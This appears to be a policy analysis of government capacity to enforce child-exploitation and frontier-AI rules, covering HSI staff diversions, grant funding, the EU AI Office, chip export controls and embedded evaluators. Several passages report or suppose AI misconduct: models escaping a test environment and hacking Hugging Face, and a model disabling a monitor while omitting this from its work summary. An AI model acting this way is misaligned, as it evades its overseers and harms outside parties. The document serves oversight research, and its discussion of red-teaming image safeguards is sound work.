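Reassigning investigators, even temporarily, can do lasting damage to a case. HSI agents had spent weeks trying to identify a young child in videos of violent abuse when their managers sent them to help arrest immigrants. The agents then lost contact with a source they had cultivated for years among online abusers, according to a person who knew about the investigation. Managers could return the agents to the case within a day, but finding another such source might take years. In Los Angeles, a whole child exploitation unit of about five people worked on immigration at one point and tried to keep up with its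 own cases at night and on weekends.

Engineers at several technology companies told reporters that federal officials were following up less often on the abuse images the companies had flagged. If so, better reports from companies would have helped less that year, because fewer agents had time to act on them.

The department's spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, denied that its work had suffered, saying that HSI was "not slowing down" and that officers were still rescuing children. She also argued that child exploitation and trafficking are connected to illegal immigration, so immigration arrests catch some abusers. That is possible, and a count of hours spent on child exploitation would miss any child protected this way. But identifying an unknown child in a video is different work from arresting people at traffic stops. Nehamas and colleagues also found that only about 8% of the people ICE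 had arrested had been convicted of a violent crime.

The drop in hours is well documented, but its effect on children is uncertain. The records suggested that HSI had arrested fewer offenders and identified fewer victims, but the reporters considered these numbers too provisional for a reliable estimate.

### More arrests, but of whom?

HSI's total criminal arrests rose 41% in fiscal year 2025, to more than 46,000. The White House called the agency's results a success and accused the New York Times, which had obtained the figures, of cherry-picking, according to the Latin Times.

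HSI did not record a type of crime for about 12,000 of those arrests. A 41% rise to 46,000 means there were about 32,600 arrests the year before, so the increase was about 13,400. The uncategorised arrests equal almost 90% of that increase. The rise would be only about 4% without them, assuming every arrest in the earlier year had a category.

In the same records, narcotics arrests fell by 11%, agents helped 20% fewer victims of human trafficking, and indictments, which are formal criminal charges, stayed flat. Some indictments may have come later than the arrests, but HSI also opened considerably fewer "significant cases", such as investigations of global drug and weapons networks. Over the same year, its civil immigration arrests, which the 46,000 does not include, rose from about 5,000 to more than 94,500.

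An agency can raise its arrest total by choosing quicker cases. If an agent spends a month on ten simple arrests instead of one investigation of an online abuse network, the total goes up even if more children remain in danger. The number of victims identified would be a better measure of the agent's work, though it also depends on which cases managers choose.

Moving agents to other work can also reduce an agency's future technical capacity. The main federal law enforcement academy postponed many courses for other agencies between September and December 2025 to make room for new deportation officers. Jason Houser, a former ICE chief of staff, writes that there is "no reserve bench of equally trained agents" to replace experienced investigators (Houser (2026), in *What Congress Needs to Ask About the Investigations That Went Dark*). He wants Congress to investigate what happened to their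 cases. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Starting in January, they will be able to demand HSI's records.

### The ICAC increase that did not pass

Governments have also promised more money for this work. In the United States, the ICAC task forces that handle CyberTipline reports depend partly on federal grants. In 2025 a group of senators proposed raising the legal limit on these grants to $70 million in fiscal year 2026, $80 million in 2027 and $90 million in 2028 (U.S. Senate's *PROTECT Our Children Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025)).

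Congress passed most of the bill in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, but without the increase. The U.S. Code now authorises $60 million for each of the three years, the same amount as in 2009. Prices have risen by about half since then, so the ceiling is worth about a third less.

Even the proposed increase would not have guaranteed the task forces more money. An authorisation of $60 million allows Congress to spend up to that amount, but the task forces receive money only if Congress also appropriates it in a spending law. In fiscal year 2018 they received $28.6 million, less than half of the authorised amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Missing and Exploited Children’s (MEC) Program* (2019). Raising the limit to $90 million that year would not by itself have increased their funding.

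Congress can also appropriate money after an authorisation has run out. The ICAC authorisation lapsed for fiscal year 2025. The budget line that includes the task forces still received $103 million, the same as the year before, according to NCJA (2025), an association of criminal justice agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that about two-thirds of the Justice Department's 151 grant programmes with a basis in federal law had expired authorisations.

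The House and Senate bills for fiscal year 2026 both proposed $105 million for that budget line, $2 million more than in 2025 but no more than in 2023. The line also pays for NCMEC and alerts about abducted children, so only part of any increase would go to the task forces.

The number of reports has grown much faster. The task forces reviewed more than 1.4 million reports of online child exploitation between 1998 and 2022 (Senator John Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Colleagues’ Bill to Combat Child Exploitation Signed into Law*, 2025). In 2025 alone, NCMEC linked 1.9 million reports to a US state, though that count overstates the growth in workload because it includes weak and duplicate tips.

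The new law may still help at little cost. It protects task forces from most lawsuits over which tips they investigate first, but not if they act with gross negligence or recklessness. Commanders who no longer fear lawsuits over unread tips can let officers concentrate on the cases most likely to lead to a child victim. The law also requires each task force to report how many child victims it identifies, how many forensic examinations it completes, and its staffing.

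Federal grants also depend on local budgets. Under the U.S. Code's *CHAPTER 211*, a task force that receives $400,000 must normally find another $100,000 from non-federal sources, though the attorney general can waive this requirement. Without a waiver, a state that cuts its share could lose the federal money too.

### Two hundred people to identify victims

In June 2026 Congress used the Secure America Act to give HSI $108.5 million for its work on child exploitation. The money is for hiring investigators and forensic analysts who identify children in abuse images, and for training HSI staff and local police. President Trump had signed the act by 10 June, according to *Cornyn Provision to Combat Online Child Exploitation Signed into Law* (2026), from Senator John Cornyn's office.

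Supporters said the money would pay for 200 new posts. Forty forensic analysts and 30 investigators would work at HSI's Victim Identification Laboratory, according to Fox News' *Trump signs Hawley measure adding 200 child exploitation investigators*. Daily Citizen's *Feds Invest in Identifying Victims of Child Sex Abuse* lists another 130 posts. The law sets no number, so HSI could hire fewer people and still comply.

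The sum is plausible for 200 people. It works out to about $540,000 a post, or $165,000 a year if HSI filled every post at once and kept it filled until the money expires in September 2029. That has to cover pay, equipment and training. After September 2029, Congress would have to provide more money or HSI would have to pay the staff from its ordinary budget.

*The Largest Investment to Combat Child Trafficking Becomes Law* (McKinnon, 2026) reports that before the law passed, only seven analysts did this work, and police had 89,000 series of abuse images showing unidentified children. McKinnon treats this as nearly 90,000 children, but a series can show several children, and the same child can appear in more than one series.

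If all 200 new staff joined the seven analysts and each could resolve one series a week, or 50 a year, they would resolve 10,350 a year. They would need almost nine years to get through 89,000 series, even if no new ones arrived, and the funding lasts a little over three years. They could still help many children in that time, especially if they start with recent images, because the abuse may be continuing. Analysts may also lose time on realistic AI-generated images of children who do not exist.

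The law is meant to prevent a repeat of 2025. HSI must spend the $7.45 billion it received in one section, including the $108.5 million, on work other than immigration and customs enforcement (U.S. Senate's *Secure America Act*). But another section gives ICE $31 billion for immigration enforcement and lets it use that money for agents and investigators from all its directorates, including HSI. HSI could therefore obey the spending rule by hiring 200 new people for child exploitation cases while moving 200 experienced ones to immigration, and children would gain little.

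Only a comparison of the total hours HSI spends on child exploitation before and after it hires the new staff would reveal such a swap. The American Immigration Council (2026), an immigrant advocacy group, points out that the law has no specific reporting or oversight provisions to require this comparison. The New York Times had to sue for the earlier figures.

### Britain's £115 million for police technology

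The British government has put more of its new money into tools. In January 2026 it promised £115 million over three years for police use of AI, as part of reforms that also expand facial recognition.

Spread evenly, this is about £38 million a year, or roughly £900,000 for each of the 43 forces in England and Wales. The £38 million is about 7% of the policing minister's estimate of yearly spending on all forensics.

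How much the money helps victims of AI abuse will depend on which tools police buy. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. It can help officers find a suspect whose photo they already have, but it cannot reveal who runs an anonymous account or get data off a locked phone. Software that sorts the images on seized laptops would help more, because it could shorten the examinations that many cases are waiting for.

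Tools also need people to run them, and some forces left their new mobile laboratories idle for lack of staff. A better test of the £115 million would be whether the time from seizing a device to getting a result falls more in forces that receive the new tools early than in those that receive them later.

### What better-designed studies found

The effect of enforcement is hard to measure because governments often hire more police where crime is already rising. A simple comparison can therefore make police look useless or even harmful. Economists avoid this problem by finding places where extra enforcement was assigned almost at random.

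*More COPS, Less Crime* (Mello, 2019) studies federal grants that paid American cities to hire police during the recession of 2009. The government scored the applications and funded cities above a cutoff. Mello compared changes in police numbers and crime in cities above and below it. Relative to cities below the cutoff, those above it increased their police numbers by about 3.2%, and the cost of crime to their victims fell by about 3.5%. This measure gives a robbery more weight than a minor theft because a robbery does more harm. The drop came mainly from fewer robberies, thefts and car thefts.

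Aaron Chalfin, Benjamin Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, found that each additional officer in large American cities prevented about 0.1 homicides a year. Larger forces also made more arrests for minor offences but fewer for serious crimes, probably because there were fewer serious crimes to solve. Counting only arrests for serious crimes would therefore make the extra officers look ineffective, just as counting total arrests would make HSI look as if it had improved.

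Tax audits provide clearer evidence of deterrence, because the government can see what people pay after an audit. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023), by William Boning, Nathaniel Hendren and colleagues, compared people the US tax agency had chosen for audit with people it had not. Because the agency chose them at random, any later difference in what the two groups paid was probably due to the audit. Audited people paid additional tax in later years worth at least three times what the audit itself brought in. An agency that counted only the money from the audit would miss at least three-quarters of the revenue it produced.

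They also studied the agency's 40% cut in audits between the 2010 and 2014 tax years. The audits it gave up would have returned more per dollar spent than its average audit, because the agency had already paid many of its fixed costs. The cut therefore saved less money and lost more revenue than it appeared to. Police laboratories may work similarly, since a force with one fewer examiner still pays for the building, the software and the accreditation.

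A new law can also have different effects depending on who enforces it. In *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2016) studied EU rules on market abuse and transparency. Countries adopted the rules at different times, often because of their parliamentary procedures, so the researchers could compare countries that had already adopted them with those that had not. Shares became easier to trade after the rules took effect, a sign that investors trusted the market more. The gains were larger in countries that implemented the rules more strictly and already had stronger securities regulation. The study did not isolate the effect of staff or budgets, but it suggests that the EU AI Act could widen the gap between strong and weak national regulators.

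These results apply only partly to AI abuse. A thief can see a police patrol, and a taxpayer who has been audited knows it could happen again, but a man who makes deepfakes at home may never hear of anyone being prosecuted for it. Extra investigators would probably deter a victim's classmate or former partner more than a stranger abroad, who is harder to catch.

Researchers would also struggle to tell whether the abuse had declined, because many victims never learn of it and publicity about enforcement can lead others to report it, as it probably did in South Korea.

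Researchers could get better evidence from HSI's new posts, because its field offices are unlikely to fill them all at the same time. If HSI drew lots to decide which offices hired first, researchers could compare how many children each office identified over the following year, and check whether its existing staff had stayed on the same work.

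## Do plans for advanced AI assume government skills that do not exist?

The agents whom Homeland Security Investigations moved to immigration work already knew how to investigate child exploitation, so their managers could restore some lost capacity by moving them back. Plans for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can be harder to staff because they often give agencies work that few governments have done before. Critics of such plans argue roughly as follows:

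1. A plan gives a public body a technical task.
2. The body needs people with particular skills, and certain tools, to do it.
3. The body does not have them.
4. It will not get them in time.
5. The plan therefore fails, or officials end up accepting what companies tell them.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that most regulators lack the computing power to test frontier models, so they depend on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. It also says agencies cannot hire enough specialists or force companies to disclose what they know. The point about disclosure is partly out of date, because EU officials gained the power to demand documents in August 2026. Reuel and colleagues made a similar case in 2024, before several of the plans below existed.

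The table sets out who has to do what. Blank cells mean that no current staff figure is available for the work.

| Plan | Technical task | Skills needed | Responsible body | Known staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Judge whether a company has tested its model properly and limited its risks | Designing and running tests of frontier models | AI Office | Over 140, about 40 of them on frontier models |
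| US controls on AI chips | Find out where chips are and who uses them | Inspecting data centres, tracing company ownership, chip engineering | Bureau of Industry and Security | 25 export control officers abroad |
| California's frontier AI law | Review reports of serious incidents | Working out why a model misbehaved and whether it could do worse | Office of Emergency Services | |
| New York's frontier AI law | Review reports of serious incidents | The same as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | |
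| US government testing of frontier models | Measure dangerous capabilities | Testing models on hacking, biology and chemistry | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | |

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how these powers escalate. The office can demand documents from a company. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model.

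If a company reports that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, the AI Office's staff have to judge whether the company's tests were hard enough to show this. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, or because the testers stopped it too soon. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers gave them more computing power. To check the company's result, the AI Office needs staff who can design a better test, and enough computing power to run it.

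It is unclear where that computing power will come from. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear guidance in the Act and warn that commercial cloud services may be unsuitable for tests involving sensitive data. Europe has public supercomputers, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine's peak performance does not show who can use it or whether it suits work on AI models.

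Only a minority of the AI Office's staff do this kind of work. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit's staff at 36 in late July. The safety unit and the unit that handles regulation and compliance had 71 staff between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The rest of the office does things such as supporting AI research and promoting uses of AI that benefit society.

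In early 2024 the Commission expected to need only about 100 people, but it told member states that the EU's budget for 2021–2027 contained no extra money for them, Euronews (2024) reported. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in September 2025 that the safety unit had no head and the AI Office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. The Commission announced an adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, only as enforcement of the AI Act began (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), about 19 months after applications closed.

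Pay is one obstacle to hiring at the AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues put basic salaries for senior technical staff there at $52,000 to $109,000. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, offers technical staff $200,000 to $340,000, and leading AI companies pay senior experts in their European offices $241,000 to $422,000. EU employees pay little tax, which narrows the gap. The Commission also hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Its hiring process takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. It has still recruited good people, including researchers from Oxford and Google.

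The office has also grown faster than these problems might suggest. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, counted about 30 people implementing it in December 2024 (Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*). If the 71 people in the two units do comparable work, the number more than doubled in 19 months, a net gain of about 26 people a year. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis gives a similar number but says the posts will become available during 2027, after the work has begun.

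The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). To get there from about 40 people, the office would have to add 30 a year for four years, slightly more than both units together have managed so far. The experts who led the drafting of the voluntary code for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the whole Act. All of these targets come from people who want stronger enforcement, and nobody yet knows how much staff time a typical investigation will take.

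The AI Office now also has the wider supervisory role that the Commission proposed for it, which probably covers Grok on X. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate CSAM or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and the office would probably be responsible for enforcing this ban against Grok. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission planned to hire 53 people for the additional enforcement duties and a regulatory sandbox.

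Despite its small team, the office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after it gained the power to do so, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he saw the requests at first hand. Makers of models that may pose large-scale risks received additional questions. About 40 specialists were clearly enough to write the questions, but judging the answers is harder. It would be much better evidence of the staff's skill if they found that a company's safety tests were too weak.

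More specialists might not have helped the office respond in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could take action, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Times also found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act.

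### Chips that Chinese companies can rent

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced AI chips and investigates smuggling. Export controls don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country and using them over the internet. The Biden administration tried to restrict this in January 2025 through a complex set of rules. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes the rules as immediately controversial under President Trump. His administration dropped them before companies had to comply in full.

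A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds 10,000 American chips. A visiting officer can compare their serial numbers with the export papers and see whether any are missing. But even if none are missing, a Chinese AI company could be renting them through a subsidiary in Singapore. To discover this, BIS would need the data centre's contracts, payment records and usage logs. It would also need analysts who can trace each customer's owners, and engineers who can work out how much computing power each customer used. The Malaysian government might also have to agree to the visit.

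BIS has few people who can do this. It has 25 export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reports officers in only nine places abroad, with one responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia, a region it describes as central to chip smuggling. At two sites a week, that officer would need about a year to visit 100 sites and would have little time to follow up.

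The tools were also weak as of mid-2025. Dunlap, a former senior agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that BIS needed more analysts, a better computer system and better data analysis to identify violations. Dunlap said some lawmakers may think agents have excellent tools, but agents sometimes feel that theirs are poor.

For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), nearly twice the $235 million that Congress provided for 2026, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The money would pay for 290 more agents and 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases. It would also pay for 38 engineers to advise on licences and testify in criminal trials, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The number of officers abroad would rise from 25 to more than 65.

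These are the right kinds of people for the new rule, but BIS may not get them. Axios (2025) reported that it asked for $303 million for 2026, partly for nearly 200 enforcement agents. Congress gave it $68 million less. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call (2026). The agents and overseas officers would cost $151.9 million, so fines would have to rise by about that much. One large case could bring in enough for a year, but large cases are irregular and take a long time to investigate.

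More agents would not remove every bottleneck. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that licensing delays, staff departures and a lack of policy direction were holding back chip exports. The November rule adds a licensing requirement, so it could lengthen both the queue for licences and the list of places to inspect. Mondaq complains that the budget request does nothing to build up licensing and guidance for exporters. This is slightly unfair, because the 38 engineers would help with licences, but most of the new posts are for enforcement.

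The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to divide its attention. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes a record number of investigations into whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs, and new rules on Chinese cars, drones and telecoms equipment. Analysts working on steel imports have less time to trace who rents data centres.

People disagree about how well BIS's leaders use the skills the agency has. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that it was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever", and that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of the House committee that oversees export controls, blames much of the agency's trouble on its leaders' distrust of career staff (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove,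 *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026)). If she is right, BIS could gain some technical capacity by listening to the experts it already employs.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. The office must review the reports, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

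New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act applies from January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

An office needs very little technical skill to receive a report but may need a lot to assess one. California's law covers, among other incidents, a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Suppose a company reports that a model disabled a monitoring program during ordinary coding work and did not mention this in its summary of the work. The reviewer has to decide whether this was a trivial error or a sign that the model might evade more important controls. The company holds the logs and the model, and its own staff wrote the report. Unless the state has someone who has done this kind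 of analysis, it will find it hard to dispute the company's explanation.

Both agencies have some relevant experience. The Office of Emergency Services houses California's cybersecurity centre, and since 2017 New York's financial regulator has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Their specialists could probably understand how a model broke into another company's network. They may have less experience of judging whether a change to the model's training would prevent another break-in.

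California gives particular reason to worry. Its law asks the state's technology department each year to recommend updates to key definitions, such as which models count as frontier models. The same department polled agencies by email and reported that they had no high-risk automated systems.

But neither state requires its officials to approve a model before release or to repeat a company's tests. A large developer in California must publish its approach to catastrophic risks and follow it. A lawyer with the right documents could prove some breaches, such as a company's failure to run a test it had promised. The claim that the state needs rare technical skills (premise 2) is much weaker for duties like these than for the EU's power to evaluate models.

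### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June 2025. The department asked it to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, study risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign models.

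The centre can do at least some of this. Prabhakar and colleagues cite its work as one of the sources for an estimate that leading Chinese systems were about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026. Such comparisons require staff who can run the same demanding tests on several models.

The American centre's predecessor also recruited a senior scientist faster than the AI Office did. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, noted that the American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as head of AI safety within about three months. The AI Office still had no head of its safety unit after more than 100 days. But one early appointment does not show how many testers or how much money the American centre has now.

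The argument is weakest here at premise 1, that the plan gives the state a definite task. The June 2025 instructions set no number of models to test and did not require the centre's approval for release. A centre with ten testers might examine two models a year and one with 100 might examine 20, and both would have followed the instructions. A staff shortage would therefore lead to fewer tests but no obvious failure. Besides the centre's headcount and budget, the most useful figure would be the share of new frontier models it tested before release. That share also depends on companies' cooperation. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors as well.

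### Replies to the argument

Few companies make frontier models, so a small team might be able to watch them all. That would count against premise 3, that the responsible body lacks the people it needs. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 companies that had signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, and many of them do not make the most advanced models. If six companies needed close attention, a unit of 36 could assign six people to each.

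Whether six people are enough depends on what they have to do. METR has about 30 staff and tests mainly for risks from AI agents, so six people could not repeat all of a large company's safety tests, but they might be able to read the results, find the least convincing test and repeat that one.

The reply also applies to the state laws, which concentrate on large developers, although Gardhouse and colleagues object that smaller companies may also build dangerous agents. It does not apply to chip controls, because even though few companies make advanced chips, BIS has to follow the chips through resellers, data centres and their customers in many countries.

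Another reply is to premise 2, that the public body itself needs the skills. On this view, fines and disclosure duties move much of the work to companies, which already have the experts. Under the EU's code, a company tests its own model, reports the results and explains why its safeguards are good enough. If the company breaks the rules, the AI Office can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

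A fine deters a company only if the company expects someone to detect the breach. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €60 million by cutting its safety tests, and the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company expects to pay the maximum whenever regulators catch it, cutting the tests still saves money on average if the chance of detection is below 10%. If it expects a fine of €150 million, that threshold rises to 40%. Larger fines therefore let regulators deter companies while detecting fewer breaches, but regulators still need people who can detect them.

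Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum fine for failing to answer a formal request for information, or giving a misleading answer, as for the other violations it covers, so a company cannot lower the maximum fine by hiding evidence. But the AI Office still needs technical staff who can notice that an answer is misleading.

Companies' duties to disclose information do help people outside the regulator catch those that break the rules. An employee can compare a company's official report with what happened inside, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for such whistleblowers. It has another for businesses that build products on a model and suspect its maker of breaking the rules. A single internal document could save the office months of testing. But officials can't rely on a whistleblower coming forward, and when none does, they have to accept the company's account, as critics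 predicted.

Negotiation could save more staff time. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. This avoids years of argument like those in the Commission's investigation of X. Somebody in the AI Office still has to be able to judge whether the fix would work, and the company will probably negotiate harder if it thinks nobody there can.

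A third reply, to premise 4 (that the staff will not arrive in time), is that laws lead governments to hire specialists. Few governments would pay for people to evaluate frontier models before any official had a duty to do so. The AI Office's growth since 2024 supports this, as does the Commission's plan to hire 53 people when it proposed to centralise enforcement. But a law is not always necessary. The UK AI Security Institute had about 250 staff by August 2025 without a comparable law to enforce, according to Transformer.

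A law is not always enough either. The AI Office gets its enforcement powers before its new posts, and BIS did not get the budget it requested for 2026. In April 2026, BIS requested the 290 additional agents for the fiscal year starting that October. Even if Congress had provided all the money on the first day of that fiscal year, BIS would have had seven weeks to recruit and train them before the rule on rented chips took effect.

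## Can companies, outside assessors and AI tools do the work instead?

A government that cannot hire specialists in time can try to reduce the number it needs. It can rely on companies to prevent AI harms, let private bodies inspect those companies, or give its own staff software that does part of the work.

### Testing models before release

If an image generator refuses to produce child abuse images, the police never have to investigate them. The obvious way to check such a safeguard is to try to defeat it. In Britain this put testers at legal risk, because a tester who succeeded would have made an indecent image of a child, which is a crime.

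The government has responded with a scheme that lets designated AI companies and child safety organisations examine generative models, as Jacques reported in March 2026. A tester can ask a model for illegal material in many ways and tell the developer which requests produced it. The developer can then retrain the model or block those requests before releasing the model to the public. The IWF welcomed the scheme but still wants testing to be compulsory.

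A clean test result does not rule out rare failures. If a model produces an abuse image on average once in every 1,000 attempts to trick it, a tester who makes 500 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. Even after 3,000 clean attempts, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, offenders who made a million attempts would get about 1,000 images.

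This calculation also assumes that the tester's requests resemble those of offenders. The IWF's analysts read offenders' conversations on the dark web, so they have a good idea of what offenders ask for, but an ordinary software company may not.

Testing before release is much less useful for models that people run on their own computers. For example, Stable Diffusion could have passed a test that did not show what Steven Anderegg's allegedly altered copy would do. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can notice misuse, close the account and repair the safeguard. It cannot do any of this for a copy that someone has downloaded, and it cannot report images it never sees to the police.

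Testers could narrow the gap by altering a model and measuring how much work it takes to remove the safeguards. If it takes only a few hours, the developer could remove sexual images from the training data before release, which is harder for a user to undo than a filter. But government duties on new models won't take existing ones out of circulation, and the police still have to enforce the ban on models built to make abuse images.

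### Assessors inside the companies

A frontier model can also do harm before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like July's attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. Some risks appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on how closely its staff supervise the model. Apollo does this kind of assessment, so it has an interest in the argument. But European regulators may miss these risks too, because the EU AI Act exempts tests before release.

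Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the researchers publish, but it can insist on removing information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

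Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and credit to run them. In August 2026 METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is seven times what Congress told the FTC to spend on the Take It Down Act in 2026.

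METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers could check much less of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Later reports may contain more of the evidence if Anthropic removes only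 the narrower categories of information it described in October.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced the Accenture deal, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November, each with a separate job:

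- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
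- Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI chose all four assessors. It also has to approve each person Transluce sends, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither Transluce nor METR takes payment, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides it with equipment and workspace. It is less clear who pays for Apollo's and Goodfire's work.

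The table compares the publication terms of three assessors.

| Assessor | What it can publish | What the company can remove | What it can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices | Information in categories fixed in advance | Whether it thinks a removal was justified |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Findings on released models, but not on internal-only ones | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether removals affected its conclusions |
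| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, without anything employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How removals and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |

Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator might have to use its legal powers to see them.

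Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so an employee with a complaint about the company may well keep quiet.

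OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

Both companies have also made commitments to the federal government. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

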